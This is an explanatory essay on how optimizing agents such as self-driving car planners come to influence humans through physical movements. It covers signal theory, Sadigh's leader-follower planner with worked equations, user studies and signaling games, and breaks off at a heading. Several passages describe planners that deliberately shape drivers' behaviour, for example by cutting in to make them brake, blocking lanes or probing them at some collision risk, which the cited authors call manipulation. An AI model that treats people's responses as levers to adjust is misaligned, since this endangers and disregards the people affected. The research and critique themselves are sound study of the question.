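# Physical actions as unplanned communication between AI agents and humans

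## What counts as communicating through an action

People who share a space with machines draw conclusions from how the machines move. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down expects it to stop, and a warehouse worker who sees a robot arm swing left takes a hand off that side of the bench. Most of these movements have an ordinary purpose and inform people only incidentally. But a machine that picks its movements by optimization can settle on one because of how people react to it, even if no designer intended that movement as a message. In the standard example, a simulated self-driving car backed up slightly at an intersection, and the human driver then went first. Biologists, philosophers, roboticists and traffic researchers have all studied parts of this subject, but they use the words "signal", "cue", "implicit" and "intentional" differently.

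### Agents, rewards and human models

An optimizing agent chooses its actions to get the highest score on a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2021) gives the usual mathematical form, a Markov game, in which several agents act in one environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agents take a joint action a. A transition function T(s, a) determines the next state, and the reward function R(s, a) scores the joint action taken in state s. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. A self-driving car's reward function might add points for progress toward the destination and subtract them for collisions, near misses and hard braking.

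Some agents optimize by planning, which means they predict the outcome of each candidate action before moving and take the one with the best predicted score. Others learn by acting many thousands of times and shifting toward the actions that earned more reward. An agent that plans around people needs a human model, which predicts how a person will respond to the agent's actions. Engineers may write this model as a formula fitted to recorded driving, or the agent may learn it. Suppose a car's human model predicts that a driver on the side road will hold back if the car creeps forward. The car then predicts that creeping forward will get it through the intersection sooner than waiting. Creeping forward therefore scores higher, and the car does it even though its reward function has no term for communication.

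### Explicit and implicit communication

*Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) gives definitions of explicit and implicit communication that are often used in robotics. Communication is explicit when the sender deliberately tries to share specific information, as when a robot nods in answer to a question or points at an object. Implicit communication conveys information that is inherent in behaviour "but which is not deliberately communicated". The paper's example is a person looking at the robot's eyes to find out what has its attention.

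The researchers tested the value of implicit communication on a humanoid robot called Leonardo. Volunteers taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. In one version, the robot's gaze followed the volunteer's pointing hand, and the robot looked confused when it could not parse a sentence. In the other, it stared ahead except to glance at a button before pressing or pointing to it, and it showed what it had understood only when asked. Across nine usable recordings per group, the task took an average of 101 seconds in the first version and 175 in the second. Volunteers in the first group could tell at once when the robot had missed a pointing gesture, because it did not look at the button.

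The comparison does not isolate the effect of gaze, because the faster robot also shrugged and made questioning faces, which are clearly gestures. It also exposes a weakness in the definitions, which do not settle whose deliberation counts. The robot's programmers wrote the gaze behaviour to show people where its attention was, so the gaze was deliberate on their part, whether or not it was on the robot's.

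Grupen and colleagues raise a related objection, that applying a definition based on intent to software requires ascribing human-like mental states to it. They prefer a notion from Joachim de Greeff and Stefano Nolfi's work on evolved robots, the "implicit signal", which an agent generates merely by its physical position as it carries out its task. In their experiments, two or more pursuers chase a faster evader. If the pursuers have only implicit signals, the first pursuer observes its own position, its partner's and the evader's, written [q1, q2, qe]. With explicit communication, it also receives a message from its partner, so the observation becomes [q1, q2, qe, m2]. Anyone can therefore distinguish the two cases by checking what the agent receives as input, without judging its intent.

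This distinction also applies to traffic. Explicit communication uses a channel that exists for communicating, such as speech, text, a horn or a lamp, while implicit communication happens through ordinary task behaviour, such as slowing down. A horn is still an explicit channel when a driver hits it by accident.

Road users seldom use explicit signals. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports on 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time. They were recorded at six crossing points in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017, with one observer watching the pedestrian and another the driver. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. But at the one zebra crossing, nearly three quarters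 of the vehicles slowed for the pedestrian. Of the pedestrians questioned afterwards in Leeds and Athens, about half said they had used no information from the driver.

The gesture figure is less certain than the one for horns and lights, because the observers have data on drivers' hands for only about two thirds of the encounters. They also dropped eye contact from the protocol after a pilot because they could not establish it with certainty. The speed limit was around 50 km/h at nearly all the sites, and Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower streets and in deadlocks, where somebody has to give way. Still, the result was much the same in all three cities. It doesn't show whether the drivers who slowed did so partly to let the pedestrian see them slowing, or only to avoid hitting anyone. Answering that question requires a second distinction, which biologists have worked out in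 most detail.

### Cues, signals and one-sided influence

Most of the information animals give off, such as their footprints, is not a message. John Maynard Smith and David Harper proposed in 2003 that a signal is an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Carazo and Font (2010), in *Putting information back into biological communication*, quote this definition along with Thom Scott-Phillips's 2008 revision, which requires the response to have evolved to be affected by that very act. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals from similar cases by asking whether the act evolved to affect the receiver and whether the response evolved to be affected by the act. A predator's height is a cue, because it did not evolve to impress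 prey, but prey respond to it because height is associated with danger. A push is aimed at moving someone, but the person who stumbles has no adaptation for responding to pushes. Scott-Phillips calls this coercion, but "one-sided influence" is a better name for machines, because the influence may be as mild as a nudge of the steering wheel.

| | The observer's response has adapted to the action | The observer's response has not adapted to the action |
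|---|---|---|
| **Selection favoured the action for its effect on the observer** | Signal: a dog bares its teeth in a contest | One-sided influence: a push |
| **Selection did not favour the action for that effect** | Cue: the height of a predator | Neither: a movement that happens to startle someone |

Applying the table to machines requires a substitute for evolution. For the agent, this is training or planning, which selects the action a that maximizes the score R(a, h(a)), where h(a) is the reaction that the human model predicts. To test why the agent chose an action, we can replace h(a) with a fixed h0, whatever the person would have done without noticing anything, and repeat the search. If the best action changes, the agent chose the original action at least partly for its effect on the person. Human responses adapt through learning and custom, which takes many encounters, whereas a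 planner can find a new movement in a fraction of a second. A newly discovered movement that works on people who have never encountered it is therefore one-sided influence at first. It becomes a signal if people come to respond to it because of what they learn from it. Game theory addresses whether the pairing of movement and response then remains stable, as an equilibrium or a convention.

Biologists expect this order because two matching adaptations are unlikely to arise at the same moment. Scott-Phillips therefore predicted, in *The evolution of communication*, that communication emerges only where cues or coercive behaviours have come first. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested this with simulated agents that searched a grid for food. Each agent had a light, which the program did not define as a message. Two numbers set how often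 an agent used its light and how closely that use tracked the presence of food, and their product, A, measured the action. Two more set how much the agent moved and how strongly it headed for other agents' lights, and their product, R, measured the reaction. The agents counted as communicating when A and R were both close to 1.

When every number started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, although it would have benefited the agents. It did emerge when agents already lit up on food, which made the light a cue, and when they already moved toward lights, a response that an agent could exploit by lighting its lamp. The first route worked more often until the researchers removed the advantage that agents got from moving around even without communication; after that, the two were about equal. The simulation leaves out conflict of interest, since agents could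 see only the lights of their own kind. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023) describes another evolutionary simulation, which followed the cue route with movement alone. When agents returned to the nest and how long they stayed there at first happened to reveal where food was, and selection later turned both into signals. Communication between a machine and people could start by either route, because people already react to movement.

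Carazo and Font object to a definition based on effects because it omits the receiver's reason for responding. That reason is information, meaning some attribute of the sender or the surroundings that correlates with the signal and makes the response worthwhile. For example, a male domestic fowl sometimes gives a food call when there is no food, and hens respond exactly as they do to a true call, so the effect doesn't distinguish the honest call from the deceptive one. The point is sound, but it concerns whether a signal is accurate, which depends on its correlation with the facts. Whether something is a signal at all depends on selection and adaptation. A car's braking can therefore be a signal and still be an inaccurate indication of whether the car will stop.

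Some roboticists doubt the split between signals and cues for a more practical reason. *Communicative Robot Signals* (Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) drops it because engineers create a robot's looks and behaviour in roughly the same period, and neither evolves in the usual sense. The paper instead divides signals into intentional ones and "consequential" ones, which are accidental by-products of some other action. That may be enough for a robot whose every movement an engineer wrote. For a trained robot, however, it groups by-products that nothing favoured with movements that training kept because people reacted well to them, and the second group is the one of interest here. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2024) also relies on intention, calling something a signal only if the emitter produces it intentionally. By that definition,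 a car whose software has no intentions cannot signal with its wheels, however reliably people respond.

### Meaning and the intention to be understood

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense, and they would still have meant this if the conductor had miscounted. As Smit summarizes Grice's analysis, a speaker who means something non-naturally intends the hearer to form a belief, and to form it by recognizing that intention.

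Very little of a present-day planner's driving meets that condition. A planner may creep forward to get a driver to yield because its human model predicts that the driver will. This plan works just as well if the driver never wonders what the car was trying to convey. The driver may still take the movement to mean something like "I'm going first", but then only the human is attributing non-natural meaning to it. Grice's distinction is useful mainly for separating what a movement indicates, what its maker meant by it, and what an onlooker took it to mean, since all three can differ.

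The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi described a middle case, which he called behavioural implicit communication, in which someone does a practical thing for its result and also, in part, so that others will see it and understand. For example, a cook wipes down the counter because it is dirty, and also so that the helper will stop bringing vegetables. The cook uses no special gesture or code. The same movement can therefore do a job and inform someone, and Holthaus and colleagues describe a similar proposal for robots. Castelfranchi's cook does have a goal concerning the helper, however. For a trained machine, the equivalent is that training favoured the movement both for its practical result and for what it communicated. Observers cannot tell this from the movement alone, because it is a fact about how the behaviour arose.

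### Three senses of "unplanned"

The word "unplanned" runs together three conditions, and each can hold without the others.

In one sense, a signal is unplanned if the designer did not write it. Engineers specify a reward function and perhaps a model of the human, and a search produces the movement. Leonardo's gaze was planned in this sense. Blythe and Scott-Phillips supplied the lights in their simulation but did not plan the meaning the lights acquired.

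In another sense, the agent has no representation of communicating, that is, of a message, an audience or a belief it might change. The robot Leonardo blinked now and then to seem alive. Its designers planned that effect, but a routine that triggers a blink need not represent anybody's impression of the robot. Planners that model humans are harder to classify. A model that predicts only what a driver will do does not represent what the driver thinks, but one that predicts what an onlooker will infer about the robot's goal comes closer to representing communication. Researchers who study legibility, which is how easily people can tell a goal from the start of a movement, build such models on purpose.

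In the remaining sense, communication is unplanned when nobody has noticed that observers rely on the action. Holthaus and colleagues remark that designers often do not know that their robot is sending any information. This sense has the most direct practical consequences. For example, pedestrians near a depot might learn to cross when a certain model of delivery van dips its nose under braking. An engineer who does not know this might then soften the braking to protect the cargo, removing the dip and the information it gave pedestrians. Once someone notices the reliance, the behaviour is no longer unplanned in this sense, even though the van has not changed.

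### Three hard cases

A car brakes for a plastic bag while a pedestrian watches from the kerb. The car would have braked on an empty street, so the braking was not selected for its effect on the pedestrian. But the pedestrian has adapted over years of crossing roads to step out when a car slows. The braking is therefore a cue, and a misleading one here, because the car will speed up again as soon as its software classifies the bag as harmless. In Grice's terms, the braking did not mean that the car was giving way, because it was not. On other days, the same car may brake early for pedestrians because they crossed sooner in training when it did. That braking would be a signal, though it would look exactly like the braking for the bag. The fowl's false food call does not settle how to classify the bag case, because the male gives that call for its effect on the hens, and the car did not brake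 for its effect on anybody. Each action has to be classified separately, on grounds that the pedestrian cannot see.

Suppose a delivery robot stops because a wheel is stuck, not because it chose to, and a passer-by takes the stop for courtesy and walks across its path. Holthaus and colleagues discuss a similar real case, in which a Fetch robot turned in a circle to reset its navigation software and people thought it was confused or being extra careful. How to classify the stuck robot's stop depends on the passer-by. A resident who has watched these robots for months may have learned that such stops tend to last, which makes the stop an accurate cue for that resident. Someone meeting a delivery robot for the first time responds as they would to a person, who might stop to let them pass. That response adapted to the behavior of people, not robots, so this case belongs in the bottom right corner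 of the table. The definitions don't specify how similar two senders must be for a response adapted to one to count as adapted to the other.

The last case is a car that inches forward to see around a parked van. If it needs one metre for a clear view and moves one metre, it is gathering information, and a driver on the main road who notices and slows is using a cue. Suppose instead that the car's planner predicts this slowing and moves the car a metre and a half. If it would have moved only one metre with the driver's reaction frozen, the extra half metre is there for its effect on the driver. It is hard to tell whether that extra movement is a signal or one-sided influence, for the same reason as with the stuck robot. Drivers have long experience of inching, and Lee and colleagues list it among the movements that earlier research found to matter more than explicit communication. But that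 experience comes from human drivers, who usually inch forward because they are about to go. The freezing test is also harder to run if the car learned its behaviour by trial and error and has no separate human model to freeze. Engineers would have to train a second car among drivers who never react and compare the two, and two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the drivers' reactions.

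## How a planner came to reverse a car as a signal

The car that backed up at an intersection is easier to examine than a car trained by trial and error, because its engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the model of human behaviour as a separate formula. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the car came to back up "without ever explicitly modeling communication". Dorsa Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail.

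At the time, self-driving software usually predicted where other cars would go and planned a path that avoided them. A car built this way waits for a gap before merging, and it can wait a very long time at a four-way stop. The Berkeley group started from the fact that other drivers react. If a car nudges into the next lane, the driver behind will often brake, which opens a gap.

### A driver as a reward function

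Sadigh models human drivers as maximizing a reward function, as the car does. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, r_H = w · φ. The features φ cover distance to the edge of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights w set how much each feature matters.

Engineers chose the features, but the weights came from recorded driving. One person drove a simulated car among several automated cars that followed fixed routes. Sadigh then applied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. The version in the thesis assumes that the probability of a stretch of driving is proportional to exp(R_H), where R_H is the total reward over that stretch. Mistakes are therefore possible, but they are less likely the more they reduce the reward. The method picks the weights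 that make the recorded driving most probable.

The modelled driver mostly trades off going fast against keeping clear of other cars. The model does not include right of way, courtesy or what the driver believes.

### Planning through the driver's response

In principle, each party could try to influence the other. A driver might speed up to discourage the car from merging, and the car might allow for that. A full treatment would model this as a game and look for an equilibrium, but Sadigh gives several reasons not to. No known method can compute one for continuous steering and acceleration when neither side knows the other's reward function. Even if one could, it would be unclear which equilibrium to choose. People also don't solve games in their heads during everyday tasks.

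The thesis therefore simplifies the driver, who takes the car's plan as fixed and makes the best of it. Let x be the current state of the road, u the car's planned sequence of steering and acceleration, and h a sequence of the same kind for the human. The predicted response is

h(u) = the h that maximizes R_H(x, u, h).

The car then chooses

the u that maximizes R_C(x, u, h(u)),

where R_C is the car's own total reward. Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The car can set u directly and can move h only through u, much as someone steers a trailer by steering the truck.

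To respond in this way, a driver would have to know the car's whole plan for the next few moments. Sadigh justifies this assumption on the grounds that the planning horizon is short, so a driver can extrapolate from what the car is already doing. The car carries out only the first step of each plan before it observes the road and plans again, a technique called model predictive control. If the driver does something unexpected, the next plan starts from what actually happened but still uses the same model of the driver.

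The remaining difficulty is speed. The planner improves u by following a gradient, which gives the change in R_C for a small change in each control. Part of that change comes through the driver:

dR_C/du = (∂R_C/∂h)(dh/du) + ∂R_C/∂u.

The term dh/du, the driver's sensitivity to the car's plan, is hard to get, because h(u) is itself the result of an optimization. With two controls at each of N time steps, the obvious approach would be to alter each control slightly and solve the driver's problem again, 2N times for every gradient. Sadigh avoids this by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in h improves the driver's reward, so

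∂R_H/∂h = 0.

This must remain true when the car changes its plan and the driver adjusts. Differentiating both sides with respect to u therefore gives

(∂²R_H/∂h²)(dh/du) + ∂²R_H/∂h∂u = 0,

and solving for the unknown term gives

dh/du = −[∂²R_H/∂h²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂h∂u].

The first bracket measures how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its peak, and the second measures how much the car's plan changes what is best for the driver. A driver whose reward drops steeply on either side of one speed will barely react. The planner can calculate both brackets from the formula for R_H, so it can plan in close to real time. It passes the gradient to a standard optimizer that finds a local maximum, so the plan may not be the best possible.

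### Why backing up scored higher than waiting

An invented example with one number for each party shows how this produces a reversing car. A car stands at an intersection and can back up by r metres. The driver on the other road chooses a speed v, and the speed that suits this driver best is k times the gap between the cars. If the gap was g before the car moved, it is now g + r, and we can write the driver's reward as

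R_H = −½(v − k(g + r))².

Its second derivative with respect to v is −1, and its mixed derivative with respect to v and r is k. The formula above then gives dv/dr = k, meaning that each metre of extra room adds k to the driver's speed. Suppose that the car gains a for each unit of the driver's speed and pays b times the square of the distance it reverses, so that R_C = av − br². The gradient is ak − 2br, which is zero at

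r = ak/2b.

With a = 2, k = 0.5 and b = 1, the best distance is 0.5 m. Backing up that far adds 0.5 to the car's reward through the driver's speed and subtracts 0.25. At r = 0 the gradient is ak = 1, so even a search that starts with the car standing still will move it backward. If a = 0, the car gains nothing from the driver's speed and the best distance is zero. It is also zero if we treat the driver's reaction as fixed, because v then doesn't depend on the car's position.

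The real planner had more variables, but Dragan described the same mechanism in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* in April 2016. The planner's model of human drivers came from highway driving, where people often speed up when they have more space, so at a four-way stop the planner could get the other driver moving by making space. Dragan called the result "a bit counterintuitive" and said that the car would not have backed up on the highway.

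One feature in the thesis may explain how highway data could have this effect at a crossing. The closeness feature surrounds the automated car with a zone that the modelled driver loses reward for entering. The zone is longest in the direction the car is pointing, so on a highway it lies mostly in the car's own lane, ahead of it and behind it. At an intersection, the front of the zone extends across the other driver's path. Backing up pulls it away, and the modelled driver can then cross quickly while losing less reward. The same weights produce the modelled driver's behaviour in both places because they apply to distances and speeds. Real drivers may not weigh these the same way at a stop sign as on a highway, and the weights came from a single driver.

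### The effect that the engineers asked for

The planner found the reversing action by search, but Sadigh had specified the effect it should have on the human driver. In the thesis, the car's ordinary reward function, R_control, favours speed and avoiding collisions. For the intersection and two highway scenarios, Sadigh added a second term, R_affect, which scores what the human does. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) says explicitly that the car backs up when its reward is higher if the person goes first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a journal article that combined and extended the Berkeley experiments, likewise describes getting a driver to go first as an effect that the robot can "target".

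The simulator code *world.py*, from Sadigh's later lab at Stanford, gives an idea of how strong such a term can be. It appears to include the intersection scenario, though it may differ from the version that the 2016 drivers faced. Both cars start at rest, a little over two lane widths from the centre of the crossing. The automated car incurs a penalty of 10 × exp(−100(y − 0.13)), where y is the position of the human's car along its own road. The penalty is more than 10¹⁹ at the starting point, y = −0.3, and falls to 10 once the human's car is one lane width past the centre, while the weight on getting too close to the other car is 60. In the terms of the invented example, a is enormous until the human is through the intersection and then almost vanishes. The next scenario in the file uses the same planner and human model but reverses the sign in the exponent. The automated car is then penalised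 if the human gets across, so it tries to keep the driver back.

The car sometimes influenced drivers without such a term. When the researchers told it only to reach a destination as quickly as possible, it merged in front of the human, because the modelled driver would brake. This is closer to what people usually mean by emergent behaviour, since nobody had asked for a change in what the human did. The reversing car is a weaker case, because the researchers asked for the driver to go first and the search found a way to make that happen.

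The car's apparent politeness therefore came from its own reward function. The 2016 planner used the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver would do. Backing up happened to make things easier for that driver, but the same calculation also led the car to cut in front of someone to slow them down. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, observed that cars had gone from too conservative to too aggressive as engineers got better at optimizing. They added a courtesy term that penalizes the car for any reduction it causes in the other driver's reward, and found that courteous cars left more space when merging in front of someone.

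### Ten drivers in a simulator

Ten people, two women and eight men, then drove against the planner. All had at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals and watched the road from above on a screen. The planner's car optimized R_control alone in the control condition and R_control + R_affect in the experimental condition.

| What R_affect rewarded | What the car did | What the drivers did |
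|---|---|---|
| Low speed of the human's car | Merged in front of it | Drove more slowly than in the control condition (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| The human's car moving left, or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Moved toward the rewarded side (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001) |
| The human crossing the intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

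The effect at the intersection is large. On average, the human crossed after the automated car in the control condition and before it in the experimental one. The high numbers in the brackets reflect repeated runs by the same ten people, so they are weak evidence of how much drivers differ. In the merging scenario, people slowed down, but their speeds did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly.

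The control condition poses a more serious problem for the usual interpretation. The control car optimized for speed and went through the intersection first, while the experimental car both held back and reversed. People might have gone first just as often if it had stood still. In the layout in *world.py*, the human also approaches from the automated car's right, and at an American four-way stop the driver on the right goes first when two cars arrive together. The study therefore supports the claim that the planner could get people to go first, but it does not establish that they did so because the car reversed. Dragan told Nextgov that backing up makes a collision less likely "compared even with the robot just sitting there". That is true of the human model, but the experiment did not include a third condition with a car that simply waits, which would have tested it.

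### How the story changed in the retelling

Nextgov reported that the robot had surprised the researchers by working out how to signal its intentions. In January 2020, Quanta Magazine wrote that self-driving cars at four-way stops had "developed the habit of backing up a bit" to signal human drivers to go ahead.

This version leaves out the simulator, so a reader would picture cars on real streets. It also leaves out the reward for getting the human to go first, which makes the cars seem to have wanted to communicate and found a way. The word "habit" suggests a behaviour built up over many encounters, but the planner computed the movement afresh at each step and could have produced it at its first intersection. The sentence appears in a passage about robots that learn people's preferences, as an example of a new behaviour that helps to resolve ambiguity about humans, but the car did not reverse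 to learn about the driver. In a different experiment by the same group, the car did move for that purpose, and it usually moved forward.

### Inching forward to learn about the driver

The planner described so far uses one fixed reward function for every driver, but some drivers would never brake for a merging car, and others are looking at their phones. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the car several possible models of a human driver and had it estimate which one matched the driver it encountered. They call this unknown the driver's internal state. In the experiments, it was either attentive or distracted, and the distracted model was a copy of the fitted model with less weight on avoiding collisions.

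The car holds a probability for each value, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each probability is multiplied by how likely that kind of driver was to do what the human just did, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The method then puts a value on learning. Entropy, written H(b), measures how uncertain a belief b is, and the planner adds the expected drop in entropy to the car's reward. In the thesis's notation, the reward at each step becomes

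λ(H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})) + r_R,

where r_R is the ordinary driving reward and λ sets how much information is worth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car inches forward, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.3. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the driver brakes and falls to 0.125 otherwise. Inching forward therefore reduces the car's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.7 on average. Waiting would reveal almost nothing, because both kinds of driver go ahead in much the same way. The planner weighs the gain of about 0.3 bits from inching forward against the risk.

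In simulation, the planner inched into the intersection. On the highway, it nudged toward the next lane or braked lightly in front of the human driver. Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in all three situations, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car's estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the car through. When drivers were distracted, the car stopped and even backed up to make space.

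This car also reversed, but its reward contained no term for the human going first. It had moved into the intersection to get information, found that the driver was not reacting, and backed away to stay safe. An onlooker could not have distinguished this from the reversing in the other experiment.

Another case in Sadigh's thesis would be even easier to misread. The car is driving beside a simulated driver who may or may not want to change lanes. It slows down and shifts away, which opens a space. Most people would take this as an invitation, but the planner chose it to find out what the driver wants. A driver who wants to merge then starts to move over, which reveals their intention. The driver also completes the merge sooner, although the car's reward included nothing for helping.

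### Signal or one-sided influence

The planner clearly selected reversing for its effect on the driver, since the extra reward depended entirely on what the driver did. The movement was therefore a signal if the driver's response had adapted to it, and one-sided influence if it had not.

Whether reversing counts as communication is hard to settle, partly because the human driver in the planner's model already knows the car's plan. Reversing therefore cannot inform the modelled driver of anything. It works in the model by moving the car out of the driver's way, so in this respect the planner's calculation is closer to clearing a path than to sending a message.

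Real drivers don't know the car's plan, so they have to guess whether it is about to go. A car that rolls backward gives them good evidence that it isn't. Dragan told Nextgov that backing up lowers the danger of a collision and also makes it plain that the robot is not moving forward. In the 2017 summary, Dragan wrote that the car was "effectively signaling to the human driver". An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a car that backs up half a metre with one that starts half a metre further back and stands still. The space would be the same in both conditions, so if people went sooner when they had seen the car reverse, they would have learned something from the movement itself.

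Even then, it would not yet be a signal in the strict sense. The drivers had no history with reversing robots, so any meaning they saw in the movement came from other experience. They know that a car that holds back is usually letting others through, and some will have seen a person back up to make room. As with the stuck delivery robot, it is unclear how much experience with other senders should count, so it is most cautious to classify the movement as one-sided influence that draws on the drivers' existing habits.

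The researchers' own vocabulary has moved in that direction. In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh calls the planner's output "influencing actions". Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) used the same leader-follower model to get more traffic onto a road. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, they note that optimizing the car's reward "can implicitly manipulate" the human's actions. "Manipulate" sounds sinister, but it describes the mathematics accurately, because the planner treats the driver's response as something to adjust, like the angle of the wheels.

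The reversing car's planner modeled only a direct link from the car's movement to the driver's, but planners can also represent what people believe. Dragan's summary covers several robots that model an onlooker's guesses about their goals and move in ways that make those guesses correct. In 2017, the group still had to write that aim into the objective. Dragan hoped that communication would eventually emerge from a robot optimizing its ordinary reward with a better model of people, in which the robot's actions change people's beliefs and those beliefs change what people do.

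### What could go wrong outside the simulator

The method depends on its model of the human driver. Sadigh writes that the model would certainly not work well in adversarial situations, where a driver is trying to outwit the car. Drivers also vary. In the invented example, if people respond half as strongly as the model predicts, with k = 0.25, the car still reverses half a metre. The benefit is then 0.25 and the penalty for reversing is also 0.25, so the car gains nothing by moving. An error on a real road could be more serious, for instance if the car expected a driver to brake and the driver did not. Sadigh calls for formal safety guarantees, longer planning horizons, and predictions that cover a range of human reactions instead of only the most probable one.

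In some of the information-gathering experiments, the car's basic reward function let it get dangerously close to the human's car and even collide with it. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response. The planner could not account for such a change because it assumed that a driver's state stays fixed during the encounter.

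This mechanism does not need a hand-written model of human drivers. A car that learns by trial and error among drivers who react to it could also learn to reverse, provided that its reward rose when they went first. A network trained only to copy recorded human driving is not rewarded for this, so it would probably back up at intersections about as often as the people in its data did.

Sadigh considers the restriction to a single human driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator. With several people, it is not obvious how to model who responds to whom, and the same movement can affect each of them differently. At a real four-way stop, another car is often waiting behind. Its driver would see the reversing lights come on and the gap start to close, and might well honk.

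## When an action has a settled meaning in a signaling game

The drivers in the Berkeley simulator had never encountered a reversing car, so the movement had no agreed meaning for them. If such cars became common, drivers could learn what reversing indicates, and cars could come to reverse because drivers understand it. Game theorists study this mutual adjustment with signaling games, which show when an action can keep a meaning and why it might just as easily have had the opposite one.

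### The parts of a signaling game

In a signaling game, the sender has a type θ, a private fact such as what it is about to do, and the receiver knows only how common each type is. The sender takes an action s. The receiver sees s, forms a belief μ(θ | s) about the type, and chooses a response a. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish these games, in which the sender's action affects the payoffs directly, from "cheap talk" games, in which the sender's message does not. A car's movement always takes some time and space, so it is never entirely cheap talk.

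In equilibrium, each type of sender does as well as it can given how the receiver responds, and the receiver does as well as it can given its belief about the sender's type. After any action that some type takes, that belief must follow from Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule does not apply after an action that no type takes, so the receiver may then hold any belief about the sender's type.

The philosopher David Lewis used a simpler version of the game in 1969 to explain how signs could acquire meaning without a prior agreement, which would itself require a language. The sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal, and the receiver chooses an act. Both get the same payoff if the act suits the state and nothing if it does not. Lewis called a pair of strategies a signaling system if it always leads to the right act. With two states and two signals, there are two such systems, which differ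 only in which signal goes with which state.

A convention in Lewis's sense is a regularity that everyone has an interest in following, although another regularity could have served instead. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, expresses this as a strict Nash equilibrium (one in which anyone who changes strategy alone does worse) in a game with at least one other strict equilibrium. In Lewis's game, only the signaling systems meet this definition.

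### One intersection, two opposite codes

An invented game applies this to the reversing car. A car and a human driver meet at an intersection. The car is equally likely to wait or go, and the driver does not know which it will do. The car first either holds still, which does not change the payoff, or reverses slightly, which lowers it by 0.1. The driver then crosses or waits.

| | Driver crosses | Driver waits |
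|---|---|---|
| **Car that will wait** | Car 1, driver 1 | Car 0, driver 0 |
| **Car that will go** | Car −10, driver −10 | Car 1, driver 0 |

The car and the driver agree on what the driver should do in each row, so the driver lacks only information. If the driver believes with probability p that the car will wait, crossing has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. So the driver should cross only if p is above 10/11, about 91%.

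Suppose waiting cars reverse, going cars hold still, and drivers cross only after a car reverses. A waiting car gets 0.9 by reversing. If it held still, the driver would wait and the car would get 0. A going car gets 1 by holding still. If it reversed, the driver would pull out in front of it and the car would get −10.1. The driver gets 1 by crossing after a car reverses and avoids −10 by waiting after a car holds still. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so "reverse means go ahead" is an equilibrium. It is a separating equilibrium because the two types of car act differently, so the action reveals the car's type.

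The opposite code, in which a hold means "go ahead," is also a separating equilibrium. Here, waiting cars hold, going cars reverse, and drivers cross only after a hold. A waiting car gets 1 and would get −0.1 by reversing, while a going car gets 0.9 and would get −10 by holding.

There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which both types act alike. If every car holds, the driver learns nothing from a hold, and crossing is worth ½(1) + ½(−10) = −4.5, so the driver waits. If the driver would also wait after a reversal, reversing would only lower a car's payoff, so no car has a reason to do it.

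| Equilibrium | Waiting car gets | Going car gets | Car's average | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse means go ahead | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Hold means go ahead | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Every car holds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both separating equilibria are strict, so either could be a convention. The pooling equilibrium is not strict, because a driver could plan to cross after a reversal and lose nothing as long as no car reverses. The game has one other equilibrium, in which waiting cars hold, going cars reverse nine times in ten, and drivers cross after roughly one hold in 110. This equilibrium is unstable. If going cars hold slightly less often, drivers do better by crossing after a hold, which makes holding worse for going cars, and both sides eventually settle on "hold means go ahead".

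The two codes work equally well, but only if both sides use the same one. If the cars follow "reverse means go ahead" and the drivers follow "hold means go ahead", drivers wait for cars that are waiting for them and pull out in front of cars that are going. Their average payoff is −5, whereas they would get 0 by ignoring the cars' movements and always waiting. A driver who is unsure which code the cars use should cross after a car reverses only if they are more than 91% sure that reversing means go ahead.

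### Ruling out the equilibrium in which nobody signals

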